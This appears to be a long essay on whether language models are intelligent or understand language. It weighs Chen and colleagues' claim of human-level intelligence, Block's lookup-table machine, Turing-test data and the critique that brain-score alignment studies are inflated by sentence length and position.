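In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that machines had already passed the kind of test Turing had in mind, and a good deal more. They concluded that current language models have general intelligence. Their starting definition was "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. They require breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (more than superficial performance in each), but not perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of working.

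Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | What it includes | Do current models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few people meet it |

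Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation. When a person converses well and solves varied problems, we infer that she is intelligent without looking inside her head, because intelligence explains her performance better than luck or trickery would. They say that the same inference should apply to machines, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

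They answer several objections by pointing to people, or to imaginary beings that we would treat like people. Readers of the Daily Nous post found gaps in some of these answers.

| Objection to language models | Reply in *Nature* | What a critic can say |
|---|---|---|
| They confidently make things up. | People have false memories and biases. | A professor can usually say where her own knowledge is thin. |
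| They have no body. | The physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. | Hawking had a body and pursued his own projects. |
| They need far more data than children do. | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. | A child who needs so little language may be learning in a different way. |
| They don't act until someone asks them to. | The Oracle of Delphi only answered questions. | Setting goals in new situations may be part of general intelligence. |

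The first criticism is weaker than it looks. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* cites a 2022 study in which language models estimated fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right. The other criticisms are harder to dismiss, especially together. Hawking's example shows that an intelligent being can have very little use of its body, and the slow chess master's shows that one can learn slowly. But no person combines having no body, learning only from an enormous quantity of text, and never starting anything unprompted. Each parallel removes one objection without showing that a system with all these differences is intelligent.

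Daniel Story, one of the readers, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it "anthropocentric bias" when critics expect a system to control a body. Chen and colleagues could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, though that would need an argument. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticizes the question instead. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so a system can have human-level intelligence in one sense and lack it in another.

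Chen and colleagues claim that language models are intelligent. How much this implies about understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If it means reliable competence, calling the models intelligent is almost the same as saying they understand, as long as their competence holds up outside the tests. If it means grasping meaning, the claim gives some support to the view that they understand, because it is hard to see how a system could reason well about practical matters in many fields without getting the meanings of words right. Bender and Koller would still want to know what connects those words to the world. If understanding means having an inner state of the kind people have, the claim doesn't show that the models understand, because it rests on a definition of intelligence in terms of tasks.

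### A machine that looks up every reply

Critics object that arguments from behaviour would also attribute intelligence to a machine that plainly has none. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. Its programmers fix a length for the test, say an hour, and write down in advance every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything said so far and sends the next line.

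Block's machine would pass any conversation test of the chosen length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. It never works anything out, because its programmers did all the thinking behind its replies beforehand.

Nobody could build it. Suppose the judge uses a vocabulary of only 1,000 words and every remark is exactly ten words long. There are 1,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, possible first remarks, and the machine needs a stored reply to each. After two remarks there are 10<sup>60</sup> possible histories. Most of these are gibberish, so suppose instead that only ten words would make sense at each place. The numbers are still enormous:

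| Remarks by the judge | Histories with 1,000 choices for each word | Histories with 10 choices for each word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 3 | 10<sup>90</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10 | 10<sup>300</sup> | 10<sup>100</sup> |

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even on the more generous count, the machine would run out of atoms to store its replies after eight remarks, perhaps a minute or two into the conversation.

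Gilestro thinks the size of the table matters, because it means that any machine someone could actually build, and that passed a rigorous enough Turing test, would have to do something more interesting than look up replies. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on the post at Daily Nous, accepts the claim about the table's size but calls it "beside the point". Block's example shows that a system without intelligence *could* produce the right behaviour, and Maudlin thinks that is enough to show that intelligence isn't just a matter of behaviour.

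Maudlin is addressing a different claim from Chen and colleagues. He is right that if someone defines intelligence as the ability to produce the right replies, a possible counterexample refutes the definition, even if it would not fit in the universe. But Chen and colleagues can treat good replies as evidence of intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on how probable such replies are from a system without intelligence, and a machine that nobody can build adds nothing to that probability.

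Maudlin adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system with generally good output can be. If he is right, the probability is not low. But he assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to settle.

Language models are not Block's machine. Gilestro's example is Llama 3.1 70B, whose settings take up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up between 4 and 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than that text, so it can't have stored all of it, let alone every possible conversation. But it may still have memorised particular passages and test questions. Gilestro also points out that gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files, exploits patterns in text without comprehending any of it. The model's size therefore rules out only one way of answering without intelligence.

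### Whether it matters where the answers come from

Maudlin's second argument doesn't need the table. When we infer that a person is intelligent from what she says, we also know that she is using a human brain and not secretly consulting a phone. He compares this to judging fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had spent years making things that look like apples, a glance would no longer be enough. He says that knowing engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should likewise change what we conclude from that text. He considers this a proper use of all the available information, not bias.

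He is right that the same output can be strong evidence in one case and weak in another. His argument gives a reason not to accept from machines the evidence we accept from people, without claiming that only living things can think. He would even find intelligence more plausible in a talking silicon-based alien than in a language model, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

Gilestro imagines finding the same language model on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal representations, but without knowing its origin. Many people would probably be readier to call it intelligent. Gilestro agrees that a system's history is real evidence, but asks how much weight it should keep as we learn more about what the system does inside. Maudlin's apple example suggests that it may keep very little. Someone who knows that a shop sells imitation apples should be suspicious of a shiny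 one, but if she cuts it open and finds flesh, a core and seeds, the shop's reputation hardly matters any more. It is much less clear what we would have to find inside a language model to settle whether it understands.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs, when only the human mind is a black box. We don't fully know how the mind produces behaviour, and we have no explanation for that behaviour that competes with intelligence. He argues that we do have another explanation for what language models do, because engineers built them and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. In his view, this explains their behaviour without any mention of understanding.

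The letter conflates a model's training with the model it produces. Engineers know how they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, but researchers still had to examine its internals to find out how it determines where to end a line. One of the four authors, the linguist Leon Bergen, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci admits that it is hard to retrace the steps inside a model, but his argument depends on the stronger assumption that those steps, whatever they are, don't amount to intelligence.

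Vannacci's closing requirement is more troubling. He says that to establish general intelligence in a machine, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. But everything a machine does comes from its mechanism, so no machine whose workings we understood could meet this requirement, however intelligent it was. The requirement also proves too much. If neuroscientists one day completed their account of how the brain produces speech and action, people would have a known mechanism that fully accounts for their behaviour, and nobody would conclude that they had stopped being intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people would still count as intelligent because the concept of intelligence comes from them. That may be so, but then the machine's known mechanism isn't what counts against it.

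### What the tests leave out

One can doubt the conclusion of Chen and colleagues without any general view about mechanisms, by doubting that the tests measure what they seem to. The result most often cited for the first tier comes from a 2025 experiment at the same university, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge was choosing between a person and a machine, so they picked the real person only 27% of the time. They were evidently going by something other than a sound idea of how people talk. Not every program passes, since judges picked the experiment's baseline, a simple 1960s chatbot called ELIZA, only 23% of the time. But GPT-4o, a far more capable model, did slightly worse, at 21%. It had not received the detailed instructions to play a humanlike character that GPT-4.5 had. The test therefore seems to measure acting ability as much as intelligence.

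In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an article on Marcus's website expanded from a short response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus extend this kind of doubt to tests in general. They say general intelligence originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas a benchmark isolates a narrow skill, and developers can train their models on very similar questions. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons succeeded with new pictures too, but nobody concluded that they had a general capacity for abstract thought.

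Gilestro objects to *blanket* versions of the complaint about training data, because people also learn from worked examples and nobody asks a mathematician to prove that she has never seen a similar problem. The comparison is good only up to a point, since an examiner can safely assume that a student hasn't memorised millions of past questions with their answers, but can't assume this about a model. The remedy, as Gilestro says, is to check. He describes a project that set an agent built on Google's Gemini to work on 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced apparently new solutions to five, and the researchers searched its reasoning for signs that it had unconsciously copied a known proof. Quattrociocchi and colleagues respond to such results by arguing that some Erdős problems stayed open because few people had tried them, and that the models mainly searched through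 and recombined existing techniques. The first point is a good reason not to make too much of five solutions, but the second would also apply to a great deal of respectable mathematics by people.

The two sides also disagree about a study that both cite, in which six language models rated the reliability of news sources. According to Gilestro, the models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. He finds it perverse that the study called the models' success an "illusion of knowledge". Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote the study, and his colleagues stress that people often withheld judgment when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident ratings even when warned that the evidence was uncertain.

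Both observations can be true. If the models were usually right, using a different method is not a fault in itself, and Gilestro is right to object to treating it as one. But unwarranted confidence is a fault in any judge, human or machine, and it matters most in cases unlike those in the test.

The economic evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite is weaker. It includes a 2025 estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and firms can be slow to adopt even a capable system. Their claim that models struggle with long chains of reasoning also describes the models of early 2026. But they say what would count as success, so others can test for it.

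### Scepticism that no evidence could change

Gilestro mainly objects to sceptics who don't say what would count as success. He calls their reasoning the mimicry trap. A person starts out convinced that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else, the person dismisses it as mere imitation, so nothing the being does can change their mind.

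Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had written them. In 1785 Thomas Jefferson wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro asks what poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the error, not the wrong done to her. Even that comparison is limited, because Wheatley was a human being, so the kind of background knowledge that Maudlin appeals to entirely supported her, and Jefferson ignored it. Her case shows how badly such reasoning can go wrong, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong when applied to machines.

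Gilestro proposes a concession test to find out whether a sceptic is in the trap. Gilestro asks the sceptic to suppose that language models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts on new problems, with ever more sophisticated internal representations. The sceptic must then say in advance what result would make them concede that this is no longer mimicry. The answer must describe a test that someone could run and that would also count for a person or an animal.

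Gilestro rejects the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that language models have no intelligence. Floridi holds that intelligence requires engaging with meanings, and that language models work only on the form of texts. Gilestro's real complaint is that Floridi offers no way to find out whether the claim about language models is true. He calls the argument tautological because its premises guarantee its conclusion, but that is true of every valid argument and is not a defect. He says he would withdraw the charge if someone supplied a way to check the claim.

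This leaves plenty of room for justified scepticism. Gilestro lists seven reasons a sceptic might accept all the evidence about language models and still have doubts, including that the models lack grounding, goals of their own and a part in social life. He regards some of these as open empirical questions and others, such as the role of the body in meaning, as largely outside his subject. He also defends "disciplined agnosticism", which means granting that models are intelligent in a functional sense, staying undecided about something more specific, and saying what would settle it.

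The sceptics discussed here fare differently under the test. Bender and Koller pass because they predicted particular failures, and one of those predictions proved false. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly pass. Vannacci fails because his requirement excludes every machine that we understand. Maudlin says that no output alone would ever persuade him, but he can still pass, because Gilestro counts evidence about a system's inner workings as well as its behaviour. Maudlin can say that he would change his mind about a machine that produced its answers in a way "appropriately similar" to ours, as long as he specifies what that similarity is.

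The framework is least convincing where it relies on Occam's razor. Some sceptics say a model lacks "real" understanding, by which they mean something that would make no difference to its behaviour or inner workings. Gilestro argues that we should drop this idea because the likelihood ratio would always be 1, so no evidence could count for or against it.

The razor works well against the idea of an extra ingredient in intelligence, but it would prove too much if applied to feelings. If all the evidence about a person's behaviour and brain would be the same whether or not she felt anything, the razor would rule out her feelings too. Gilestro avoids this by limiting his argument to intelligence and leaving out consciousness. He therefore has no answer to someone who, like Searle, ties understanding to consciousness, and he takes Geoffrey Jefferson's demand for "emotions felt" no further than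 Turing did.

For the other senses of understanding, his framework and Maudlin's argument both imply that we have to look inside the machine and the person to find out how alike they are. Neuroscientists have tried to do this by recording people's brain activity while they read or listen, and checking how well a language model's internal states predict the recordings.

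## Language models that predict brain activity

Researchers call a language model's accuracy at predicting brain recordings its *brain score*. High scores have encouraged large claims. An article that reached a wide audience through Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* said the links between AI and the cortex let us interpret commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like". That would matter to someone like Maudlin, who wants to know whether a machine produces its answers much as people do.

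### From the scanner to a score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Participants read or listen to a text while a scanner records their brain activity. Functional MRI, the most common method, tracks changes in blood oxygen in *voxels*, small blocks of brain tissue. Some studies use electrodes on the brain's surface instead, which pick up much faster changes.
2. The researchers give the same text to a language model and save the numbers that one of its layers computes. OpenAI's GPT2-XL, from 2019, has 48 layers, each with 1,600 numbers per token.
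3. For each voxel, a linear regression learns to predict the activity *y* from the model's numbers: y = b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>1600</sub>x<sub>1600</sub>. It chooses the weights *w* that work best on one part of the text. Most researchers also penalise large weights, because 1,600 weights could otherwise fit the noise in a few hundred recordings.
4. The researchers predict the activity for the rest of the text, which the regression has not seen, and calculate the correlation between prediction and recording.
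5. They divide this correlation by the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score that the noise in the recordings allows. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, estimate it by predicting one participant's activity from everyone else's. A correlation of 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.4 gives a score of 0.5.

Researchers fit only the regression to the brain recordings, not the language model. A high score therefore means that the model's numbers already contained information about the text that a weighted sum can use to predict brain activity.

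### The 2021 result and what training adds

The main source for the claim that language models resemble the brain is *The neural architecture of language*, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published in 2021. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, call it the most cited study of its kind and summarise its results. Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one set it accounted for 100% of the variation that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain relies on prediction when it processes language, much as predictive coding proposes. They claimed that models and brains share a computation, which is a weaker claim than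 that models understand in any of the three senses.

The title of *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests another possible reason for the match. Models may fit brain data because they discover useful features of language, whether or not the brain learns by predicting.

AlKhamissi and colleagues, from MIT, Georgia Tech and the Swiss university EPFL, studied how the match with brain activity develops during training. They tested eight Pythia models of different sizes, using versions saved at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. The brain score stayed at the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply until about 8 billion and then levelled off. Larger models did not reliably score higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of features.

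The brain score followed the models' progress in grammar quite closely, but it followed their progress in world knowledge and reasoning less well, because those abilities kept improving after the score had stopped rising. Its link with next-word prediction also faded after about 2 billion tokens, as did its link with reading times, which the researchers had for 180 people. Early in training, people tended to read slowly the words to which the models gave a low probability. Later the models became better than people at predicting the next word, and this match weakened.

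### A high score without any words

The argument from brain scores to likeness runs:

1. If a system's internal states predict brain activity well, the system processes language as the brain does.
2. GPT2-XL's internal states predict brain activity well.
3. So GPT2-XL processes language as the brain does.

Schrimpf and colleagues had already found that untrained networks, which have random settings and have learned no language, also predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They accepted the implication and suggested that the design of these networks makes them somewhat brain-like even before training.

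Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found parallel cases that are much harder to accept. They reanalysed the same three sets of recordings, focusing mainly on two experiments in which people read short passages in a scanner. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, with a four-second gap before the next. Brain recordings change slowly, so neighbouring sentences tend to have similar recordings whatever their content.

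Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, a method called a shuffled split. If the second sentence of a passage went into the test set, the first and third were probably in the training set. A regression could then do well by predicting something close to the recordings for the neighboring sentences.

Feghhi and colleagues tested how much this leak mattered by building a baseline that contains no language. It encodes only which passage a sentence belongs to and how near the sentence is to the others in that passage. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments, and it accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

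A contiguous split fixes this problem by keeping each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The baseline then scores zero by design, while GPT2-XL does worse than before but still predicts some brain activity. GPT2-XL's middle layers now do best, whereas its early and late layers had looked most brain-like with shuffled splits.

Some of what the baseline picks up from the leak could reflect language rather than error, because sentences in one passage share a topic. Hadidi and colleagues say that no one can separate the two with these recordings. But the baseline contains no words, so it can't show how people process them.

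### Counting words

Feghhi and colleagues then used contiguous splits to measure how much of GPT2-XL's success simple features could account for. Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 10% of the variation in the recordings, a simple feature alone explains 9%, and the two together explain 11%. GPT2-XL adds 2 percentage points to what the simple feature explains. That is 20% of the 10 points GPT2-XL explains alone, so the simple feature accounts for the other 80%. The table gives the actual figures for the two passage experiments. Each row includes the features in the rows above it.

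| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's success, 384 sentences | Share, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the sentence and its place in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| A fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Which sense of a word applies, such as "mouse" the rodent or the device | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For the untrained version of GPT2-XL, the first row alone accounted for 98.4% and 100%. According to Feghhi and colleagues, this is because an untrained network adds a small positive amount to its numbers for every token, so their total over a sentence reflects its length. The network also marks each token's position, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar numbers. A word count does not process language as the brain does, so line 1 of the argument is false as it stands.

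This also casts doubt on a finding by AlKhamissi and colleagues. Even when they held out whole topics, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones, which they attributed to how such networks combine words in context. Their best untrained design added a position marker to each word, as we should expect if the recordings depend partly on position.

Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to more than 40 models. They used position and word count as a baseline, and added fixed word lists for the passages when these improved the baseline.

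| Recordings | Language-free baseline's share of GPT2-XL's success, shuffled splits | Simple features' share, contiguous splits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people reading passages (MRI) | over 80% | over 85% |
| 5 people reading separate sentences (electrodes) | over 50% | over 80% |
| 5 people listening to stories (MRI) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The figures for the stories mean little, because GPT2-XL explained almost none of the brain activity there once the researchers held out whole stories for testing. With contiguous splits, the link between brain scores and next-word prediction also disappeared among models that take context into account. That link had been one of the main reasons for thinking that the brain and the models share an objective.

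### What the models still explain

Defenders can break the parity by showing that trained models predict something the simple features don't. For the passages, two of the three ways of reading out GPT2-XL's numbers gave significantly better predictions than the simple features. But adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels for the passages and 4.7% of electrodes for the separate sentences.

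Some of the features in the baseline are also less trivial than they sound. The fixed word lists come from patterns in large bodies of text and contain a good deal of information about what words mean. If they predict brain activity, the lists and the brain may share a representation of meaning, though a simple one. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises over the course of a sentence, apparently because the reader is building up its meaning. Subtracting everything that word position predicts may therefore remove part of the process under study.

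Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the three sets of recordings. They also reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, only one of which had shuffled its data. Studies with longer stories often do find that models that are better at predicting the next word have higher brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues titled an earlier version of their paper *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, but in the published version they say only that some apparent alignment is spurious.

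Other work supports the claim that learning a language matters. According to *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, the correlations with brain activity are specific to models trained on human language. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models on brain recordings in three languages and found that models trained mainly on one language did worse on the others. These results are difficult to explain by sentence length alone, because sentence length does not depend on what a model has learned.

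*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the pattern of brain-prediction scores across the models' layers did not follow how unexpected each word was, although it should have if word prediction explained the match. The paper concludes that the match is more robust, but less informative about shared computation, than people had thought.

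*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) offers a bolder defence. It describes models trained to predict brain activity *badly* while remaining good at predicting text. These models lost linguistic competence, especially in tasks about meaning and sentence structure. It infers that alignment with the brain is necessary for such competence. A more modest explanation is that the brain and the tasks both depend on information about meaning and structure, and the training removed some of it from the models. The result would still be evidence of shared information, but it wouldn't show that a model has to work like a brain.

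Models have done worse on stricter tests. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports that none of its 146 combined results met all the requirements it set. A model had to predict held-out brain recordings and beat controls such as random numbers and the model's own numbers shifted out of step with the text. It also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities among brain signals. Removing one kind of information from the model had to harm the matching predictions in particular. Finally, the model had to do well relative to how reliably brain recordings predict one another.

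To check that the test could be passed, Jia also put brain recordings in the model's place. In one data set, recordings from one session reproduced the pattern of similarities in another session. In a second data set, one person's recordings did not reproduce the pattern in another person's, so a language model's failure to do so in that data set is weak evidence against it. Jia says the results do not settle in general whether language models can align with brains.

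*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) avoids some of the trouble by comparing related models. It takes six models specialised for different kinds of thinking and, at every voxel, subtracts their average score from each model's score. It then ranks the models by how much better each one predicts activity inside a particular brain system than outside it. Subtracting the average should cancel the effect of whatever all six models have in common, which probably includes sentence length and position. The remaining scores depend on differences between the models, which are easier to interpret than a single high score.

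### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to line 1 on logical grounds. They find that researchers often reason from the rule "if the model correlates with human data, the model does what humans do". This rule implies that a model that doesn't do what humans do won't correlate with human data.

Researchers don't reason that way. If someone alters a few pixels in a photograph of a panda, too slightly for a person to notice, an image network may label it a gibbon. The network is plainly not doing what people do, but researchers try to improve it rather than conclude that it never correlated with human data. Guest and Martin take this as a sign that nobody really believes the rule.

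We can't conclude that a model works like a brain just because it predicts brain activity. It is much easier to believe that a model that works like a brain will predict brain activity, but inferring the first claim from the second is a mistake, which a seminar announcement from the University of Basel (2021) calls affirming the consequent. For example, a quartz watch predicts the positions of a pendulum clock's hands almost perfectly without having a pendulum.

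Scientists can still treat a good prediction as evidence, and Guest and Martin say they don't recommend deductive rules for such problems. But the word counts and the untrained networks, which are quite unlike the brain, can also score well, so a high score is good evidence of similarity to the brain only if these baselines fail the same test.

### The same dispute about vision

Vision researchers had already argued about this. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected to ranking image networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that recognises cats by their fur can predict responses in a brain that recognises them by their outline.

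To find out which of two features a system uses, researchers have to separate them. When people see a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they usually call it a cat, but many networks trained on photographs called it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to run more experiments like this, which change one thing at a time, and to rely less on scores from large collections of photographs.

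Their article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes replies from other researchers. James DiCarlo, Schrimpf and others defended shared benchmarks and said that a theory of vision must be exact enough to run on actual images. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network doesn't refute the whole approach. Bowers and colleagues agreed that such networks would have an important role in explaining vision, but disagreed about how to judge the networks' similarity to people.

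DiCarlo's side has a good answer to the complaint about benchmarks in general, because a benchmark can include the image of the cat with elephant skin. Golan's point is a defence of the research programme, but not of the claim that a particular existing network sees as people do.

More recent work suggests that the usual scores do miss large differences between models. Each visual region of the brain resembles the other regions to different degrees, so a model of one region should resemble the others to those same degrees. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests models for this pattern. It is very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce the pattern, and models with nearly equal usual scores differ sharply on this test.

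Regression can also overstate how closely a model resembles the brain, because it gives weight to the parts of the model that help predict brain activity and ignores the rest. A network could get a high score even if most of its units had no counterpart in the brain. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a method for identifying which parts of an image network match brain activity.

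### Why a match is not understanding

Suppose a language model predicted brain recordings for new stories better than any list of simple features, in several languages, and also reproduced the pattern of similarities among brain regions. It would be reasonable to say that the model and the brain represent some of the same things about language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) makes a restrained claim of this sort, that there is "at least some correspondence" between the two. It adds that this is not one-to-one, since models also learn things like predicting line breaks.

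Even a strong match between a model and brain recordings wouldn't show how each system arrives at the information or what it does with it. The match might support Piantadosi and Hill's view that a model can learn how concepts are related, but it wouldn't show that the model's words are connected to things in the world, which is what Bender and Koller think is missing. It also wouldn't show whether the model has an inner state of the kind people have, because the regression only shows that the model's numbers carry information about the recordings.

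Brain scores are a poor substitute for directly testing whether a model is reliably competent. Most of the studies concern the brain's *language network*, a group of regions that respond strongly to language and only weakly to strings of meaningless words. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite patients with damage confined to the language areas who have lost linguistic abilities but can still do mathematics, reason and work out what other people are thinking. A model could therefore match the language network perfectly and still lack much of what we expect from someone who understands a story.

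GPT2-XL predicted 100% of the explainable variation in brain activity in the 2021 study, but it belongs to the family of models that gave no useful advice to someone fleeing from a bear. If a perfect brain score were enough for understanding, this 2019 model would have had as much understanding as the test could detect.

A low score wouldn't prove that a model understands nothing, either, since even Searle allowed for thinking Martians with brains unlike ours.

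## When a comparison with the brain is informative

People in these disputes compare machines with brains for three purposes. Some use the brain as a counterexample, pointing out that it also has the property that supposedly prevents machines from understanding. Some use it to show that matter can understand, since brains do. Others treat a machine's resemblance to a brain as evidence that the machine understands. A comparison that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

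### Counterexamples and possibilities

A counterexample can differ greatly from the other things a claim covers. Penguins refute the claim that everything with wings can fly, no matter how closely they resemble bats. Similarly, if a sceptic claims that nothing made of parts that pass signals can understand, the brain refutes the claim, however much brains and computers differ in other ways.

The comparison is informative only if brains have the property in the same sense as the machine. Suppose a sceptic says that a computer can't understand because it only follows rules, and a friend answers that brains follow rules too, because they obey the laws of physics. In that sense, a falling stone also follows rules. If the sceptic meant that the computer works through a stored list of instructions, the friend has to show that brains do that too, which is far less certain.

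Anyone who accepts that brains are physical and that they understand must also accept that matter can understand. Searle agreed with his opponents about this. But it doesn't support the claim that any present machine understands. Birds showed that things heavier than air could fly, but nobody in 1890 could infer from this that a particular flying machine would leave the ground. The brain's example doesn't even show that a digital computer could understand, since brains may have causal powers that no program supplies. That conclusion requires another premise, such as functionalism.

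### When likeness counts as evidence

Treating likeness as positive evidence is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a general form for such arguments, which here becomes:

1. The brain and the model are alike in certain known ways.
2. The brain understands.
3. So the model probably understands too.

According to the encyclopedia, a rule that every likeness makes the conclusion more probable and every difference makes it less so "justifies too much". In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" works for swans much as "has the same length as" works for lines. For instance, if one swan has the same colour as another, the second has the same colour as the first, and the same is true of lines and their length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would take this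 as even slight evidence that lines of the same length do.

An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the comparison is a stronger argument for life on ancient Mars than for life there today.

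In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. She distinguished *horizontal* relations, which are the likenesses between two things, from *vertical* relations, which connect the properties within each of them. A likeness between a brain and a model is horizontal, and the connection in the brain between the shared property and understanding is vertical. Hesse required the vertical connection to be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the new case was known to lack something essential to the original one. For example, physicists learned a lot by comparing heat to a fluid, but she thought the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

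The demand for a causal connection is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning agreed with the electricity in his laboratory, including colour and crooked path. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and this attraction, but they regularly occurred together.

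Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows for such cases. He requires a *prior association*, some clear connection between the shared property and the inferred one in the familiar case. He also requires *potential for generalization*, meaning there is reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case and no known difference that would break it.

The discovery of a painkiller shows how this works. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs with a chemical structure like morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. Morphine also relieves pain, so he guessed that meperidine might too, and later tests showed that it did.

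A test that indicates understanding in people may not indicate it in a machine. Psychologists tell children a story in which someone moves an object while another character is away, and ask where the absent character will look for it. A child who names the original place has probably understood that the character has a false belief. But Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that published tests of this kind were probably in GPT-4's training data, so it could have answered them correctly from memory.

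Another test involves a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the usual version, the character can't see inside and believes the label. When a researcher made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the character would know what was in it.

### Two further conditions

A comparison between a brain and a machine must meet two more conditions. First, it must describe both at the same level. Keller and Eisenmann explain the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. When a shopkeeper and a cash register add up the same bill, they solve the same problem, perhaps by different procedures and certainly with different materials.

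Someone who says "a person thinks about what to say, but a model only multiplies numbers" is comparing the person's thinking with the model's low-level operations. At a similarly low level, the person's neurons only exchange chemicals and electrical signals. Defenders of machines can make the opposite mistake by describing both systems so vaguely that they are bound to look alike. Both process information, but Searle thought one could say the same of a stomach.

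The other condition is that the shared property must be rare among systems that don't understand, or its likelihood ratio will be close to 1. A property isn't necessarily rare just because it is connected to understanding in the brain. Storing information is part of how a person understands a story, but notebooks store information too. Schaumann's evidence was good because no other drugs were known to curl the tails of mice. Many brain scores are weak evidence because a word count can produce them too.

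### How Claude adds 36 and 59

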